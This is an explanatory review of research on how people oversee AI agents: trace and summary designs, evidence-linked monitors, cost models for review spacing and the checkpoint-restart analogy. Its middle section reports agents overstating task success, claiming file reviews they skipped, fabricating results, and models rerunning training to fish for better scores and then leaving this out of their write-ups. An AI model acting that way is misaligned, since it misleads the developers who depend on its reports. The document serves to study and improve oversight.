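*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether presenting an agent's work better helps people find its mistakes. Its three studies used Magentic-UI, a system in which an agent browses the web and the user sees its plan, actions, summaries and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

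In the first study, participants ran several web tasks at once using the existing trace. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical errors, the result was wrong in one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe lists and ten of twelve comparisons of aquarium prices. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Only half of those participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the log, which listed three items added to the cart, although the cart held two.

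Participants found the trace wordy and repetitive, which made it hard to return to a task after doing something else. Three wanted clearer markers for changes to the plan.

The second study compared three kinds of summary of finished tasks: a flowchart of the agent's actions, a short written answer with links to screenshots, and a "specification" that listed the task's requirements, ticked those the agent had met, and stated the assumptions it had made. Participants correctly judged 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the written answer and 65% with the specification. They also took longest with the specification, averaging 525 seconds per task, compared with about 390 for each of the others. Each design was used with different tasks, so some of these differences may reflect how hard the tasks were.

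Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable. Any summary of the agent's approach can mislead reviewers in this way, since a sensible approach can still contain a mistake in one step.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added the specification to the full trace. Each requirement had a mark for met, unknown or contradicted, and clicking on it opened the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the original trace and four with the redesigned one, with a soft limit of five minutes per answer. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages and averages.

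| | Original trace | Redesigned trace |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time, all answers | 233 s | 221 s |
| Average time, wrong answers caught | 271 s | 230 s |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Participants using the redesigned trace spent about 15% less time on the errors they caught, and 5% less overall. They didn't catch more errors. The two extra correct judgements came from accepting right answers that people using the original trace had rejected. Participants who accepted a wrong answer were more confident about it with the redesigned trace, which could make them less likely to check it again.

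With 12 participants, even the time saved on caught errors is uncertain, and the confidence interval includes the possibility of no difference. The researchers also prepared the requirement marks by hand from the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly recorded as met got a green tick, which may have caused some of the misplaced confidence. Many participants repeated the task themselves in the browser, which could have hidden a real difference between the two traces. People who review work every day would probably not repeat the task.

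### Linking findings to evidence

Another approach is to have a separate program pick out the decisions that a person should check, with the evidence for each. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) describe a method of this kind, the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph. For the record of an agent's session, it works as follows:

1. Software divides the record into units, each of which is a paragraph by the agent or a tool call with its result. Every unit keeps its original text, its position and an identifier.
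2. The software groups units that belong to the same activity, and labels them as the user's demand, the agent's action or its response.
3. It then groups the activities by task and links tasks that refer to each other or follow one another.
4. A language model, called the monitor, reads the arranged record and writes a finding. The finding describes a decision, its practical effect and the choice that the user should confirm, and it cites one or two units by their identifiers.

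The first three steps don't use a language model, so the evidence is always original text from the record. The software also rejects any citation that isn't on the list of available units. A similar method, applied to code, groups each operation with its conditions and results.

Sun and colleagues tested the method with eight models as monitors. One test used 100 real coding sessions in which the user objected to something the agent had done. Each monitor read the record up to the objection and had to find the decision that led to the objection. Monitors cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of sessions with the raw record, depending on the model, and in 37% to 61% with the arranged record. All eight models did better with the arranged record.

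For three of the models, the average share with correct evidence when using the raw record fell from 67% in the shortest third of sessions to 42% in the longest third. Arranging the record added about 11 percentage points in the longest third. The drop suggests that automatic summaries could become less reliable in long sessions, where reviewers need them most, although those sessions may also have involved harder decisions.

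False alarms also matter, because each one takes some of the reviewer's time. In a further test, GLM-5.3 working from the arranged record raised a warning in 54% of the sessions that needed one and 16% of those that didn't. With the raw record, the figures were 46% and 36%. GPT-5.6 Luna raised a warning in 94% of the sessions that needed one but also in 84% of the others, so a developer who relied on it would have to check nearly every session.

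Models didn't always correctly interpret the evidence in their input. Sun and colleagues examined the failures of three monitors on the 100 coding sessions and found that the model's input had included the relevant events every time.

They also built the method into OpenAI's Codex, so that the agent had to check its own work against the evidence. On each of five research tasks, they compared one run with the method and one without it. In one task, the agent without the method reported that a check of an outside service had passed, but the check had only reused stored responses. The agent with the method reported that it had not tested the live connection. On the payment job, a mistake like the first agent's could leave the new provider untested when the shop switched over.

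These measurements show that models find evidence more often when software arranges the record. They don't show whether a human reviewer would save time or catch more errors, because no people took part.

### The agent under review writes the account

The main objection to agent-written summaries is that the agent is describing its own work. If it misunderstood the refund rules, it will probably describe the refunds as finished, because it doesn't know they are wrong. Training may add to the problem. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, note that current rewards may favour responses that say the work is complete, while honest reporting is harder to measure.

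In 37% of 435 work reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents, at least one claim was false or went beyond what the agent's records supported. In a separate set of 339 such claims, which users had challenged and the agents had then admitted or corrected, 69% overstated the success of the task. One agent reported that it had fixed a database so that the necessary tables would exist, but its code discarded every instruction for creating them. The user found out only by restarting the server and getting the same errors.

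Sorting out a disputed claim took an average of 4.3 more turns from the user and 12.7 minutes of the agent's time, which excludes the time the user spent reading and replying.

Agents also overstate how much they have read. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review sets of files and used their tool calls to check which files they had read. A file counted as read if a single line unique to it reached the model. Even so, agents left at least one file unread in 68% of 1,140 runs. In 80% of those runs, the agent either claimed a full review or didn't mention the unread files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read every file.

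Pull request descriptions look much more accurate at first. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna et al., 2026) found a serious mismatch between description and code in only 1.7% of 23,247 pull requests. The rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. The most common problem among 432 partial or serious mismatches classified by hand was a description of changes the agent had not made (45%).

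But the 1.7% comes from a simple score that checks whether a description's length fits the size of the change, and whether the file types and kind of task it mentions match the actual ones. The score can detect a description that mentions tests when no test file has changed, but it can't detect whether refunds work. It also found only 55% of the mismatches that people had identified in a sample of 600 pull requests, so the true rate is probably higher.

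*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that agents' descriptions resembled their code changes slightly more closely than human descriptions did. The same caution applies to this result, because a sentence about refunds will resemble refund code whether or not the code is correct.

In Gong and colleagues' data, developers accepted 28% of the pull requests whose descriptions didn't match the code, compared with 80% of the others. The mismatched pull requests that merged took an average of 56 hours, compared with 16 for the others. The extra 40 hours, which Gong and colleagues describe as wasted, are elapsed time rather than time spent reviewing. Reviewers left fewer comments on mismatched pull requests, some of which were probably unfinished work that nobody was reviewing.

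Research agents seem to be at least as unreliable. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites a benchmark in which coding agents produced fabricated or invalid experimental results in about 80% of inspected cases. It also warns that nearly all the evidence on such reports comes from expert review or a single AI judge.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, describes a test that shows why checking individual statements may not be enough. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a new way of training language models. Sol's method achieved 15% of the gain from a recent human invention, and Fable 5's brought no improvement. Both models repeated almost identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a better score. Fable 5 noted during the work that its reruns were "purely to fish for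 better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing and only for some of the measurements. Sol's write-up did not mention its own reruns.

Both write-ups also described the methods in detail without making clear that the methods did little or borrowed from existing work. Owen and Bye write that these descriptions weren't directly untrue, but the researchers still had to check every result. Linking each sentence to its evidence wouldn't have revealed the missing reruns, because no sentence mentioned them.

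### Checking the account without reading everything

The harness can record each command, file access and message as it happens, and software can work out their combined effect, so a summary doesn't have to depend on the agent's account. Hossain and colleagues tested this with 80 people, who decided whether to approve requests like the one to send report.csv. Half the requests broke a restriction the user had set. Each participant used one of four displays.

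| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| The exact action, the user's restriction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, organised around their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Reviewers approved fewer dangerous requests when they had more facts, but they took more than twice as long. They were about five seconds faster when the display stated the combined effect than when it showed the log. They may also have approved fewer harmful requests, but with 20 people per display, the difference could be due to chance. When the harm depended on a chain of steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each of these two displays.

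The statements that participants saw were all correct. In a separate test, the software behind them detected 89% of violations when it had a complete record and 86% of those that depended on earlier steps, but only 64% when parts of the record were missing. On the payment job, a program that records only file changes would miss a live test charge. A record of effects also doesn't explain why the agent chose them, so the developer might still want the agent's own reasons.

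A separate model can also check what the agent wrote. Yang and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to build a detector that compares each claim in a report with the record of the work. On 419 reports, the detector scored 93% on a measure that balances missed problems against false alarms. The same model scored about 13 points lower when it was simply asked to look for unfaithful claims. But a model that summarises or checks the work can have the same faults as the agent. Smyth and colleagues tested agents as reviewers, and most of them skipped files. A harness can catch this particular fault by using the tool calls to list the files the reviewing model opened.

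A person can also spot-check a few claims against the evidence. Suppose 10% of the claims in a summary are false. A developer who checks 22 claims at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one false claim in a summary of 50 claims, and a 91% chance in a summary of 500. So finding out that a summary is unreliable doesn't have to take longer as the task grows.

Spot checks are much worse at finding one particular error. If only one claim is false, checking 22 at random has a 44% chance of finding it in a summary of 50 claims and a 4% chance in a summary of 500. Spot checks also can't find an error that the summary leaves out, unless the developer samples steps from the trace as well.

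Reviewers probably benefit from checking claims of success first. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test of agents that build other agents, agents claimed the work was complete in all nine final reports that the records didn't support. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports in which agents admitted partial completion or failure.

### When a summary stops paying

Suppose a summary cuts inspection of the 400-step job from 100 minutes to 20 but omits 10% of the serious errors that a full inspection would have caught. The developer saves 80 minutes, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the missed errors would do.

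Let *T* be the time saved, *w* the developer's hourly cost, *m* the share of errors omitted and *E* the average number of serious errors per job that a full inspection would catch. The summary causes an average of *m* × *E* extra missed errors per job. If each one costs *C*, the summary pays as long as *m* × *E* × *C* is less than *w* × *T*. The break-even cost is therefore

*C* = (*w* × *T*) / (*m* × *E*)

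At $50 an hour, 80 minutes cost $66.67. With 10% of errors omitted, the break-even cost is $667 divided by *E*.

| Serious errors per job that full inspection would catch | Break-even cost per missed error |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | $6,667 |
| 0.5 | $1,333 |
| 1 | $667 |
| 2 | $333 |

A refund error that overpays 100 customers by $40 each costs $4,000. Reviewing the summary instead of doing a full inspection would then save money only if a full inspection caught such an error in fewer than one job in six.

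The calculation assumes that the developer catches every error the summary shows. If she overlooks 10% of those, perhaps because the summary makes her too confident, the total share missed rises to 19%, and the break-even cost at one error per job falls from $667 to $351.

A poor full inspection has the opposite effect, making the summary look better only because the full inspection catches so few errors. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people fixed only 39% of the silent defects. If the developer did no better with the raw output, a job containing one serious error would have an *E* of 0.39, and the break-even cost would be about $1,710.

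She can also use the summary for just part of the job. If the refund and checkout code accounts for 30 of the 100 minutes, she could inspect that code in full and cover the rest from a summary in 14 minutes. She would spend 44 minutes and wouldn't rely on the summary where mistakes would do the most harm.

For a longer job, the break-even cost stays the same if the summary and the number of errors both grow in proportion to the number of steps. If the developer still spends only 20 minutes reviewing an 800-step job, she saves 180 minutes. With two serious errors and 10% of such errors omitted from the summary, the break-even cost rises from $667 to $750. But a summary with half as much room per step will probably omit more. The break-even cost falls below $667 if the omitted share exceeds 11.25%, and at 20% it is $375.

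## How far apart to space reviews: the checkpoint-restart model

Some earlier examples put a gate every 20 steps of the payment job and others used four gates, without giving a reason to prefer either. Placing gates closer together repeats the fixed review cost more often, while spacing them further apart puts more work at risk each time. People who run long computer programs face a similar choice in deciding how often to save a program's state, and they have had a formula for it since 1974.

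### Saving a program's state before a crash

A program that runs for a week without saving its state loses all its work if the machine crashes on the last day. Operators therefore have long programs save their state at intervals, so that they can restart from the latest saved state, called a checkpoint. Saving every minute wastes time, but saving only once a day risks losing a day's work.

Suppose saving takes *δ* minutes, the program saves after every *τ* minutes of work, and crashes come *M* minutes apart on average. Saving adds *δ*/*τ* minutes to each minute of work. A crash comes halfway through an interval on average and destroys *τ*/2 minutes of work, which adds about *τ*/2*M* per minute. The sum of the two,

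*δ*/*τ* + *τ*/(2*M*)

is smallest when they are equal, so the best interval is

*τ* = √(2*δM*)

Young derived this rule in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* (1974) by averaging the lost time over every possible crash time. He assumed that crashes are random and that saving takes far less time than the time between crashes. On an IBM 360/50 where jobs failed every 14.72 hours on average and saving took 15 seconds, the best interval was 21 minutes. At that interval, saving and lost work each add about 1.2% to the running time. Saving every 5 minutes or every 90 minutes would raise the total from 2.4% to more than 5%.

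The rule has stayed in use for fifty years, according to *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024). Daly (2006), in *A higher order estimate of the optimum checkpoint interval for restart dumps*, made it more accurate for machines that crash often. He added the time needed to restart, and allowed for crashes during a restart and for several crashes in one interval. His formula is

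*τ* = √(2*δM*) × [1 + ⅓√(*δ*/2*M*) + ⅑(*δ*/2*M*)] − *δ*

when *δ* is less than 2*M*, and simply *τ* = *M* otherwise. The resulting run time is within 0.2% of the best possible.

If saving takes 5 minutes and crashes come once a day, Young's rule gives 120 minutes between saves and Daly's gives 117. If crashes come every 15 minutes, they give 12.2 and 9.1 minutes. The restart time doesn't appear in Daly's formula because it lengthens the whole run by the same factor whatever the interval.

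### Errors that stay hidden until a review

Young assumed that operators learn of a failure almost as soon as it happens. But an agent that misreads the refund rules keeps working, and nobody notices the mistake until a reviewer inspects the segment. By then, every later step may depend on it. The cautious response is to discard the whole segment and restart from the last approved state.

In October 2026, Zhao and colleagues derived a spacing law for this case, which adapts earlier work on hidden computer errors to agents that work in separate steps. It measures all costs in agent steps. A review costs *c*, so if the developer's time at one gate costs as much as 16 agent steps, *c* is 16. Each step has the same chance *ε* of introducing an error, and the reviewer catches every error. The derivation has three parts:

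1. One attempt at a segment of *k* steps, including its review, costs *k* + *c*.
2. The attempt passes only if all *k* steps are correct, which has probability (1 − *ε*)<sup>*k*</sup>. The agent therefore needs (1 − *ε*)<sup>−*k*</sup> attempts on average.
3. The task has *n*/*k* segments.

The expected total cost is the product:

*T*(*k*) = (*n*/*k*) × (*k* + *c*) × (1 − *ε*)<sup>−*k*</sup>

To find the cheapest spacing, let *β* = −log(1 − *ε*), using the natural logarithm. For small error rates, *β* is almost the same as *ε*. The logarithm of the cost per step is log(1 + *c*/*k*) + *βk*, and its slope is zero when *k*<sup>2</sup> + *ck* = *c*/*β*. Solving for *k* gives

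*k*\* = ½ × (√(*c*<sup>2</sup> + 4*c*/*β*) − *c*)

When *cε* is small, this is close to √(*c*/*ε*). In the same terms, Young's rule would give √(2*c*/*ε*), since errors come 1/*ε* steps apart on average. The factor of 2 is missing here because a hidden error wastes the whole segment, whereas a crash wastes half of it on average.

### An example with 396 steps

The table covers a job of 396 steps with an error rate of 1% per step and a review cost of 16 steps. The job is four steps shorter than the payment job so that it divides evenly. The formula gives a spacing of about 33 steps. The step and review counts include repeated attempts.

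| Spacing | Segments | Steps the agent runs | Reviews | Cost per step of the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 396 | 400 | 400 | 17.2 |
| 11 | 36 | 442 | 40 | 2.74 |
| 22 | 18 | 494 | 22 | 2.15 |
| 33 | 12 | 552 | 17 | 2.07 |
| 44 | 9 | 616 | 14 | 2.12 |
| 66 | 6 | 769 | 12 | 2.41 |
| 132 | 3 | 1,492 | 11 | 4.23 |
| 396 | 1 | 21,191 | 54 | 55.7 |

Review accounts for nearly all the cost when a person approves every step. If the only check comes at the end, the agent would need more than 50 attempts to get all 396 steps right, and a real team would give up long before that.

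Spacing reviews anywhere from 22 to 44 steps apart keeps the total within about 4% of its minimum, so a team doesn't need to know its error rate precisely. Underestimating the rate by a factor of four would lead a manager to space reviews 72 steps apart, and overestimating it by the same factor would lead to a spacing of 13 steps. Either mistake raises the total by a little over a fifth.

The review cost *c* depends on what the team wants to save. Five minutes of a developer's time at $50 an hour costs $4.17, or 16 agent steps at 26 cents each. In El-Ramly's two worked examples, model use cost roughly 10 cents and $1.40 per action. At those prices, the same five minutes would equal 42 and 3 steps respectively, and the best spacing would be 47 and 16 steps. A team that cares most about the delivery date would measure *c* in time instead. If a step takes three minutes, a *c* of 16 corresponds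 to 48 minutes of waiting and review at each gate.

Cheaper agent steps therefore justify wider spacing, but as *c* grows, *k*\* approaches a limit of 1/*β*, or about 99 steps at an error rate of 1%. Even if the agent worked for free, spacing the gates further apart than that would take more of the developer's time, because she would have to review more failed attempts.

She may also spend time explaining each rejection, but this hardly affects the best spacing, since the number of errors to explain is about the same wherever the gates are. If each explanation takes as long as 10 agent steps, the best spacing falls from 33 to 32.

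### Tests on chains of arithmetic

Zhao and colleagues tested the law with GPT-6 Astra on chains of 16 calculations. At each step, the model multiplied a number by one constant, added another and kept the last 16 digits. It made a mistake in about 4.9% of steps. The researchers estimated this rate on separate problems and fixed their forecasts before the main tests.

They first counted each check as 1, 4 or 16 model calls. They forecast that total calls would be lowest with checks every 4, 8 and 16 steps respectively, and the measurements matched each time. With a spacing of 4 and a check counted as one call, they forecast a total of 24.4 calls and measured 24.2. The match at 16 calls per check is weaker evidence for the formula, which gives almost the same total for spacings of 8 and 16 in that case.

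A second test compared several ways of keeping the failure rate below 10%, including repeated sampling and a check after every step. The decision rule had chosen a check every 4 steps in advance, with each check counted as 0.874 of a model call. On 100 new chains, this policy used the fewest calls of those that demonstrably met the target. One chain failed, and the policy used 25.2 calls, exactly as forecast.

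In both tests, a program did the checking. It combined the known constants for a segment into a single formula and calculated the right answer, and the researchers did not count the computation this took. No program could check a payment migration this way, so the tests confirm the arithmetic of repeated attempts but provide no evidence about human reviewers. The error rate also varied sharply between points in a chain, whereas the law assumes it is constant.

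### Growth at the best spacing

The best spacing depends only on *c* and *ε*, so a longer task simply has more segments of the same length. The cost per step at that spacing is approximately

1 + 2√(*cβ*)

which doesn't depend on *n* either. With constant review cost and error rate, the total cost at the best spacing therefore grows linearly. The table compares this with other policies, using the same error rate and review cost as before.

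| Policy | 396 steps | 792 steps | Growth exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate every 33 steps | 819 | 1,638 | 1.00 |
| Gate at every step | 6,800 | 13,600 | 1.00 |
| Four gates in all | 1,244 | 6,262 | 2.33 |
| One final check | 22,048 | 2.3 million | 6.7 |

With four gates, growth becomes strongly superlinear once a single error can waste a whole segment, because the chance of an error-free segment falls exponentially with its length. Four gates had looked like the efficient choice when the formula left out rejections, with a growth exponent of 0.87.

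The result is different if teams give agents longer tasks only as the agents become more reliable. Suppose the error rate has halved to 0.5% by the time an agent gets the 792-step job. The best spacing widens to 49 steps and the total comes to about 1,343, so doubling the length multiplies the total by 1.64. The part of the total beyond the job's own steps grows by only 30%. A company that compared its short tasks from one year with its long tasks from the next could therefore see sublinear growth, even though the total for any one agent grows linearly with task length.

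The review cost may also rise during a task, if the developer has more to recall at each return. Suppose it is proportional to position, so that a review at step *s* costs *gs*. With evenly spaced gates, the total cost of reviews grows as *n*<sup>2</sup>. If the gates move further apart as reviews get more expensive, the extra cost per step near position *s* is about 2√(*gsε*), and adding this up over the task gives

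(4/3) × √(*gε*) × *n*<sup>1.5</sup>

For example, if the error rate is 1% and the review cost rises by 0.4 of a step for every 100 steps, reviews and repeated work add about 73 steps to a 400-step job and 211 to an 800-step job, an exponent of 1.54. The total, including the job's own steps, has an exponent of only 1.10 over this range, because those steps make up most of it.

The exponent of 1.5 holds only while *cε* is small. When reviews are very expensive, the spacing is already close to its limit of 1/*β* and can't widen much further, so the overhead grows as *n*<sup>2</sup> again.

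### Only the fixed part of a review justifies wider spacing

So far *c* has been the same for every segment length, but longer segments take longer to inspect. If inspection time is strictly proportional to the number of steps, wider spacing doesn't reduce total inspection time, because the developer still reads the same 396 steps. Wider spacing only increases the amount of work she rejects.

Zhao and colleagues model this case by giving each review a fixed cost *v* plus *η* for each step reviewed. The formula for the best spacing stays the same, except that *v*/(1 + *η*) replaces *c*. If there is no fixed cost, it is best to review every step.

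On the payment job, a review takes five minutes plus a quarter of a minute per step. If five minutes are worth 16 agent steps, a quarter of a minute is worth 0.8. This makes *c* 16/(1 + 0.8), or about 8.9, and reduces the best spacing from 33 steps to 26. The time spent reading each step shortens the best spacing because rejecting a segment wastes that time as well as the agent's work.

The formula requires separate estimates of the fixed and variable parts of review time, which few teams have. A manager who timed reviews of 33-step segments would measure 13.25 minutes each. If she treated all of that time as fixed, she would put gates 47 steps apart, and the job would cost about 9% more than with gates 26 steps apart.

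When many agents share a reviewer, more frequent reviews also lengthen the queue, so a busy team should leave more time between reviews than the formula gives.

### Reviewers who miss errors

The law assumes that the reviewer catches every error. Suppose instead that she approves 60% of wrong steps, about as many as participants did in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, and rejects 5% of correct ones. If a job has 400 steps, each with a 1% chance of error, and she reviews every step, the finished job still has a 92% chance of containing at least one error, compared with 98% without any review.

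More checks would help if they were independent. Zhao and colleagues analyse a policy in which several checks must all approve a step before the agent continues. Each additional check multiplies the odds that an approved step is wrong by 0.60/0.95, which is the chance of approving a wrong step divided by the chance of approving a right one. To keep the chance of a faulty job below 10%, a 400-step job would need eight checks per attempted step, and an 800-step job would need ten.

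The totals are about 4,900 and 13,500 checks, a growth exponent of 1.47, which is partly due to rounding up to whole checks. So if reviewers are fallible and the whole job has to meet a fixed standard, the number of checks grows faster than the length of the task, even with everything else constant. No team would check each step eight times, and human checks are rarely independent. For example, two developers who both rerun the supplied example will both miss the same refund error.

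Adding an automatic check between reviews is more practical. In an example from the same paper, the agent makes an error in 5% of steps, running a step costs 1 unit, and a perfect review costs 2. With reviews alone, the best spacing is about 5 steps, at an average cost of 1.81 units per completed step. The example then adds an automatic check after every step, which costs 0.2 units, catches 99% of errors and wrongly rejects 5% of correct steps. Reviews can then be 51 steps apart, and the average cost falls to 1.41 units.

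Automatic tests could serve this purpose on the payment job, but they would have to catch nearly all errors, including the silent defects that generic checks tend to miss.

### Reviewers who repair work instead of discarding it

A developer who finds one wrong line in a 33-step segment will usually ask the agent to fix that line rather than redo all 33 steps. If every error takes the same effort to repair however late she finds it, the spacing of reviews doesn't affect the amount of rework. Each extra review then only adds its own fixed effort, so a single review at the end takes the least effort overall.

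That is too optimistic when later work builds on the error. If the agent stored prices without tax at step 30, the developer may have to redo everything that used those prices. In an intermediate case, she can identify the first wrong step and restart the agent from just before it, which requires a saved state at every step. With an error rate of 1% and a review cost of 16, the best spacing is then about 52 steps instead of 33, and the cost per step falls from 2.07 to 1.69.

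So the law for discarded segments probably places reviews too close together for independent edits, and is more accurate for chains of dependent decisions. The payment job includes both, since a wrong label on the checkout page takes a minute to correct at any stage, while a wrong data format affects most of the work that follows.

### Redoing work is not replaying it

A conventional program that restarts after a crash repeats the same calculations and takes about as long as before. An agent has to decide again what to do, and may take different steps. *RippleCP* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) measured how much a saved state helps a restarted agent.

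The researchers used 12 real software problems from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of coding tasks with hidden tests. For each problem, they ran matched pairs of recoveries in which the system saved the agent's state at a given point in one branch but not the other. They then stopped the agent at the same later step in both branches and let it recover. They ran 106 recoveries in all and based their main results on the 10 problems the agent solved.

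| | First saved state | Second saved state, one step later |
|---|---|---|
| Time originally spent on the protected work | 156.5 s | 41.8 s |
| Recovery time without this saved state | 200.8 s | 99.5 s |
| Recovery time with it, including the time to save | 100.8 s | 100.6 s |
| Time saved | 100.0 s | −1.1 s |

The first saved state recovered 64% of the time spent on the work it protected. The second recovered nothing (95% interval −9.5 to 8.4 seconds), although by Young's reasoning it should have saved nearly 42 seconds. Saving took only about 4.4 seconds, too little to explain the difference. Agents that lost the second stretch of work finished about as quickly as those that kept it.

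The tasks were a poor test of spacing because their runs had only three or four steps, and the first step took 73.9% of the working time. A step in this study is a whole turn by the agent, with many tool calls. The average run had about 29 tool calls or other recorded actions, 25 of them in the first turn. Akewar and Ranjan therefore advise saving the state after the first step, and expect later saves to matter more in work with several time-consuming stages.

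If redoing lost work generally took 64% as long as doing it the first time, the best spacing in the 396-step example would widen from 33 steps to 39. But no person took part in this study, and a rejection differs from a crash because the agent has to do something different instead of safely repeating what it did before.

A rejection can also change the next attempt's chance of success. An agent that misread the refund rules may misread them again if the reviewer says only that the result is wrong, whereas a clear explanation could make the second attempt much more likely to succeed than the first. Zhao and colleagues show that if the error rate stays within known limits, the cost does too. If the error rate varies between 0.5% and 2%, depending on what has happened so far, a gate every 33 steps costs between 1.75 and 2.89 per step of the job. These limits hold even if attempts aren't independent,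 but the reviewer still has to catch every error.

### One check at the end of a chain

Economists have analysed a similar trade-off from the employer's side. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a job as a fixed sequence of steps. A worker can do a step by hand or have AI do it and check the result. She can also have AI do several steps in a row, called a chain, and check only the result of the last one.

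If the final check takes *t* minutes and the steps succeed with probabilities *q*<sub>1</sub>, *q*<sub>2</sub> and so on, the expected cost of the chain is

*t* / (*q*<sub>1</sub> × *q*<sub>2</sub> × …)

because the worker checks a new attempt each time until everything is right. The AI's own work costs nothing in this model. For identical steps with an error rate of 1%, the cheapest chain therefore has about 99 steps, the same as the limit in the spacing law when reviews are very expensive. An attempt at a chain that long succeeds only 37% of the time.

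When steps differ, as they usually do, a single check at the end can be worthwhile even if the AI is bad at one of them. In an example from the paper, a worker needs 25 minutes to do the first step by hand, 6 for the second and 8 for the third. AI succeeds at them 95%, 30% and 90% of the time, and checking the third takes 4 minutes. (The paper gives no unit of time; minutes are used here for illustration.) If the second step stood alone, the worker would be better off doing it herself. But having AI do all three and checking only the last takes 4/(0.95 × 0.30 × 0.90), or 15.6 minutes, on average, compared with 35.4 if she does the first two by hand and lets AI do the third.

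The saving depends on the assumption that the final check takes 4 minutes no matter how many steps came before it. Demirer and colleagues argue that checking a report takes the same effort whether AI only wrote it or also did the analysis behind it. This is doubtful, since a reader can't tell from a well-written report whether the analysis was right. They acknowledge that a longer chain could take longer to check, and say chaining would still save time if the extra checking took less time than handling the added step separately.

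Their data show that AI tends to do neighbouring steps. The researchers combined lists of tasks in 872 occupations with records of which tasks people gave to the AI model Claude. Chains averaged 1.45 steps, longer than in any comparable random arrangement of the same data. In a separate set of 525 business processes, the average was 1.16. A task was also 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to go to AI if the task immediately before or after it did, after adjusting for differences between occupations or kinds of activity.

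The model also predicts less use of AI where the steps suited to it are far apart. The researchers found this pattern in the business processes but could not detect it in the occupations, where a language model had supplied the order of the tasks. They describe all these results as associations, not causal effects.

The averages of 1.45 and 1.16 can't be compared with a spacing of 33 agent steps, because a step in these data is a whole piece of work, such as drafting a report, which might take an agent dozens of steps. The records also show only that people used AI for a task, not whether anyone checked the result, so they can't show whether employers' placement of checks matches the model.

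## Which points in a task to review

Under the spacing law, reviews are equally spaced because every step is assumed to have the same error rate and every review to take the same time. Real steps differ, though. On the payment job, the choice of data format matters far more than a label on the checkout page. Later reviews may also take longer, because the developer has more to read. If she has time for only a few reviews, she has to decide where they will help most.

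### What people do when a run goes wrong

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, began by watching eight people use real agents for five tasks, such as planning a trip and turning scanned invoices into a spreadsheet. In four of the tasks, participants checked the result only at the end. When it was wrong, they mostly followed the same routine, whatever the task or the interface:

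1. Confirmation: they compared the final screen with what they had expected.
2. Diagnosis: they skimmed the whole record, then went through it from the beginning until they found the first mistake.
3. Correction: they told the agent what had gone wrong.
4. Redo: they waited while the agent repeated everything from the wrong step onwards.

One exception was a participant who knew the cooking game Overcooked well and skipped straight to the stage where the mistake had to be. Some people also preferred to fix a small error in the finished file themselves. In tasks such as choosing a hotel, it wasn't always clear what counted as an error.

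Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end, but one said she would rather do the task herself than check every step. Checking at the end is still common. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, 52.3% of survey respondents said they check the result after the agent finishes.

### A rule for choosing the points

Zhou and colleagues turned this routine into a rule that minimises the expected time to finish the task correctly. Suppose the user has approved everything up to step *i*, and the next review comes after step *j*. The expected time from there to the end of the task is

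*T*(*i*, *j*) = *C* + *P* × *V*(*j*) + Σ *p*<sub>*m*</sub> × [*D*<sub>*m*</sub> + *R*<sub>*m*</sub> + *V*(*m* − 1)]

*C* is the time the confirmation takes, and *P* is the chance that all the steps since *i* are right. *V*(*j*) is the shortest expected time from step *j* to the end. The sum covers every step *m* that could be the first wrong one, and *p*<sub>*m*</sub> is the probability that it is. *D*<sub>*m*</sub> is the time to find and explain that error, and *R*<sub>*m*</sub> is the time the agent needs to redo steps *m* to *j*.

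A program works backwards from the last step, where there is always a review, and finds the best point for the next review from each possible starting point. Each step can have its own error rate and times, though the time to explain a correction doesn't affect which points the program chooses.

One unreliable step can change where a review should go. In the payment job, suppose a 40-step stretch already ends with a review and the developer can add one more. If every step has an error rate of 0.5%, the best place for it is the middle. But if the first step is choosing the data format, and the agent gets that wrong 20% of the time, the best place is straight after that step. Moving the review there from the middle reduces the expected rework from about six steps to four. If the agent gets the format wrong only 10% of the time, the best place is about ten steps in, where the review also covers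 some of the ordinary work.

### A user study with 48 participants

Zhou and colleagues tested the rule on 48 people from a university community. Each person supervised a simulated agent that filled a shopping cart, edited images and played Overcooked. They did each task twice with different content, once with a check only at the end and once with checks where the rule placed them. The tasks had 8 to 16 steps, and the agent made the same kind of mistake at the same point in both versions. Each participant also did one run without an error, so they would not always expect one.

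| Task | Check at the end only | Checks along the way | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
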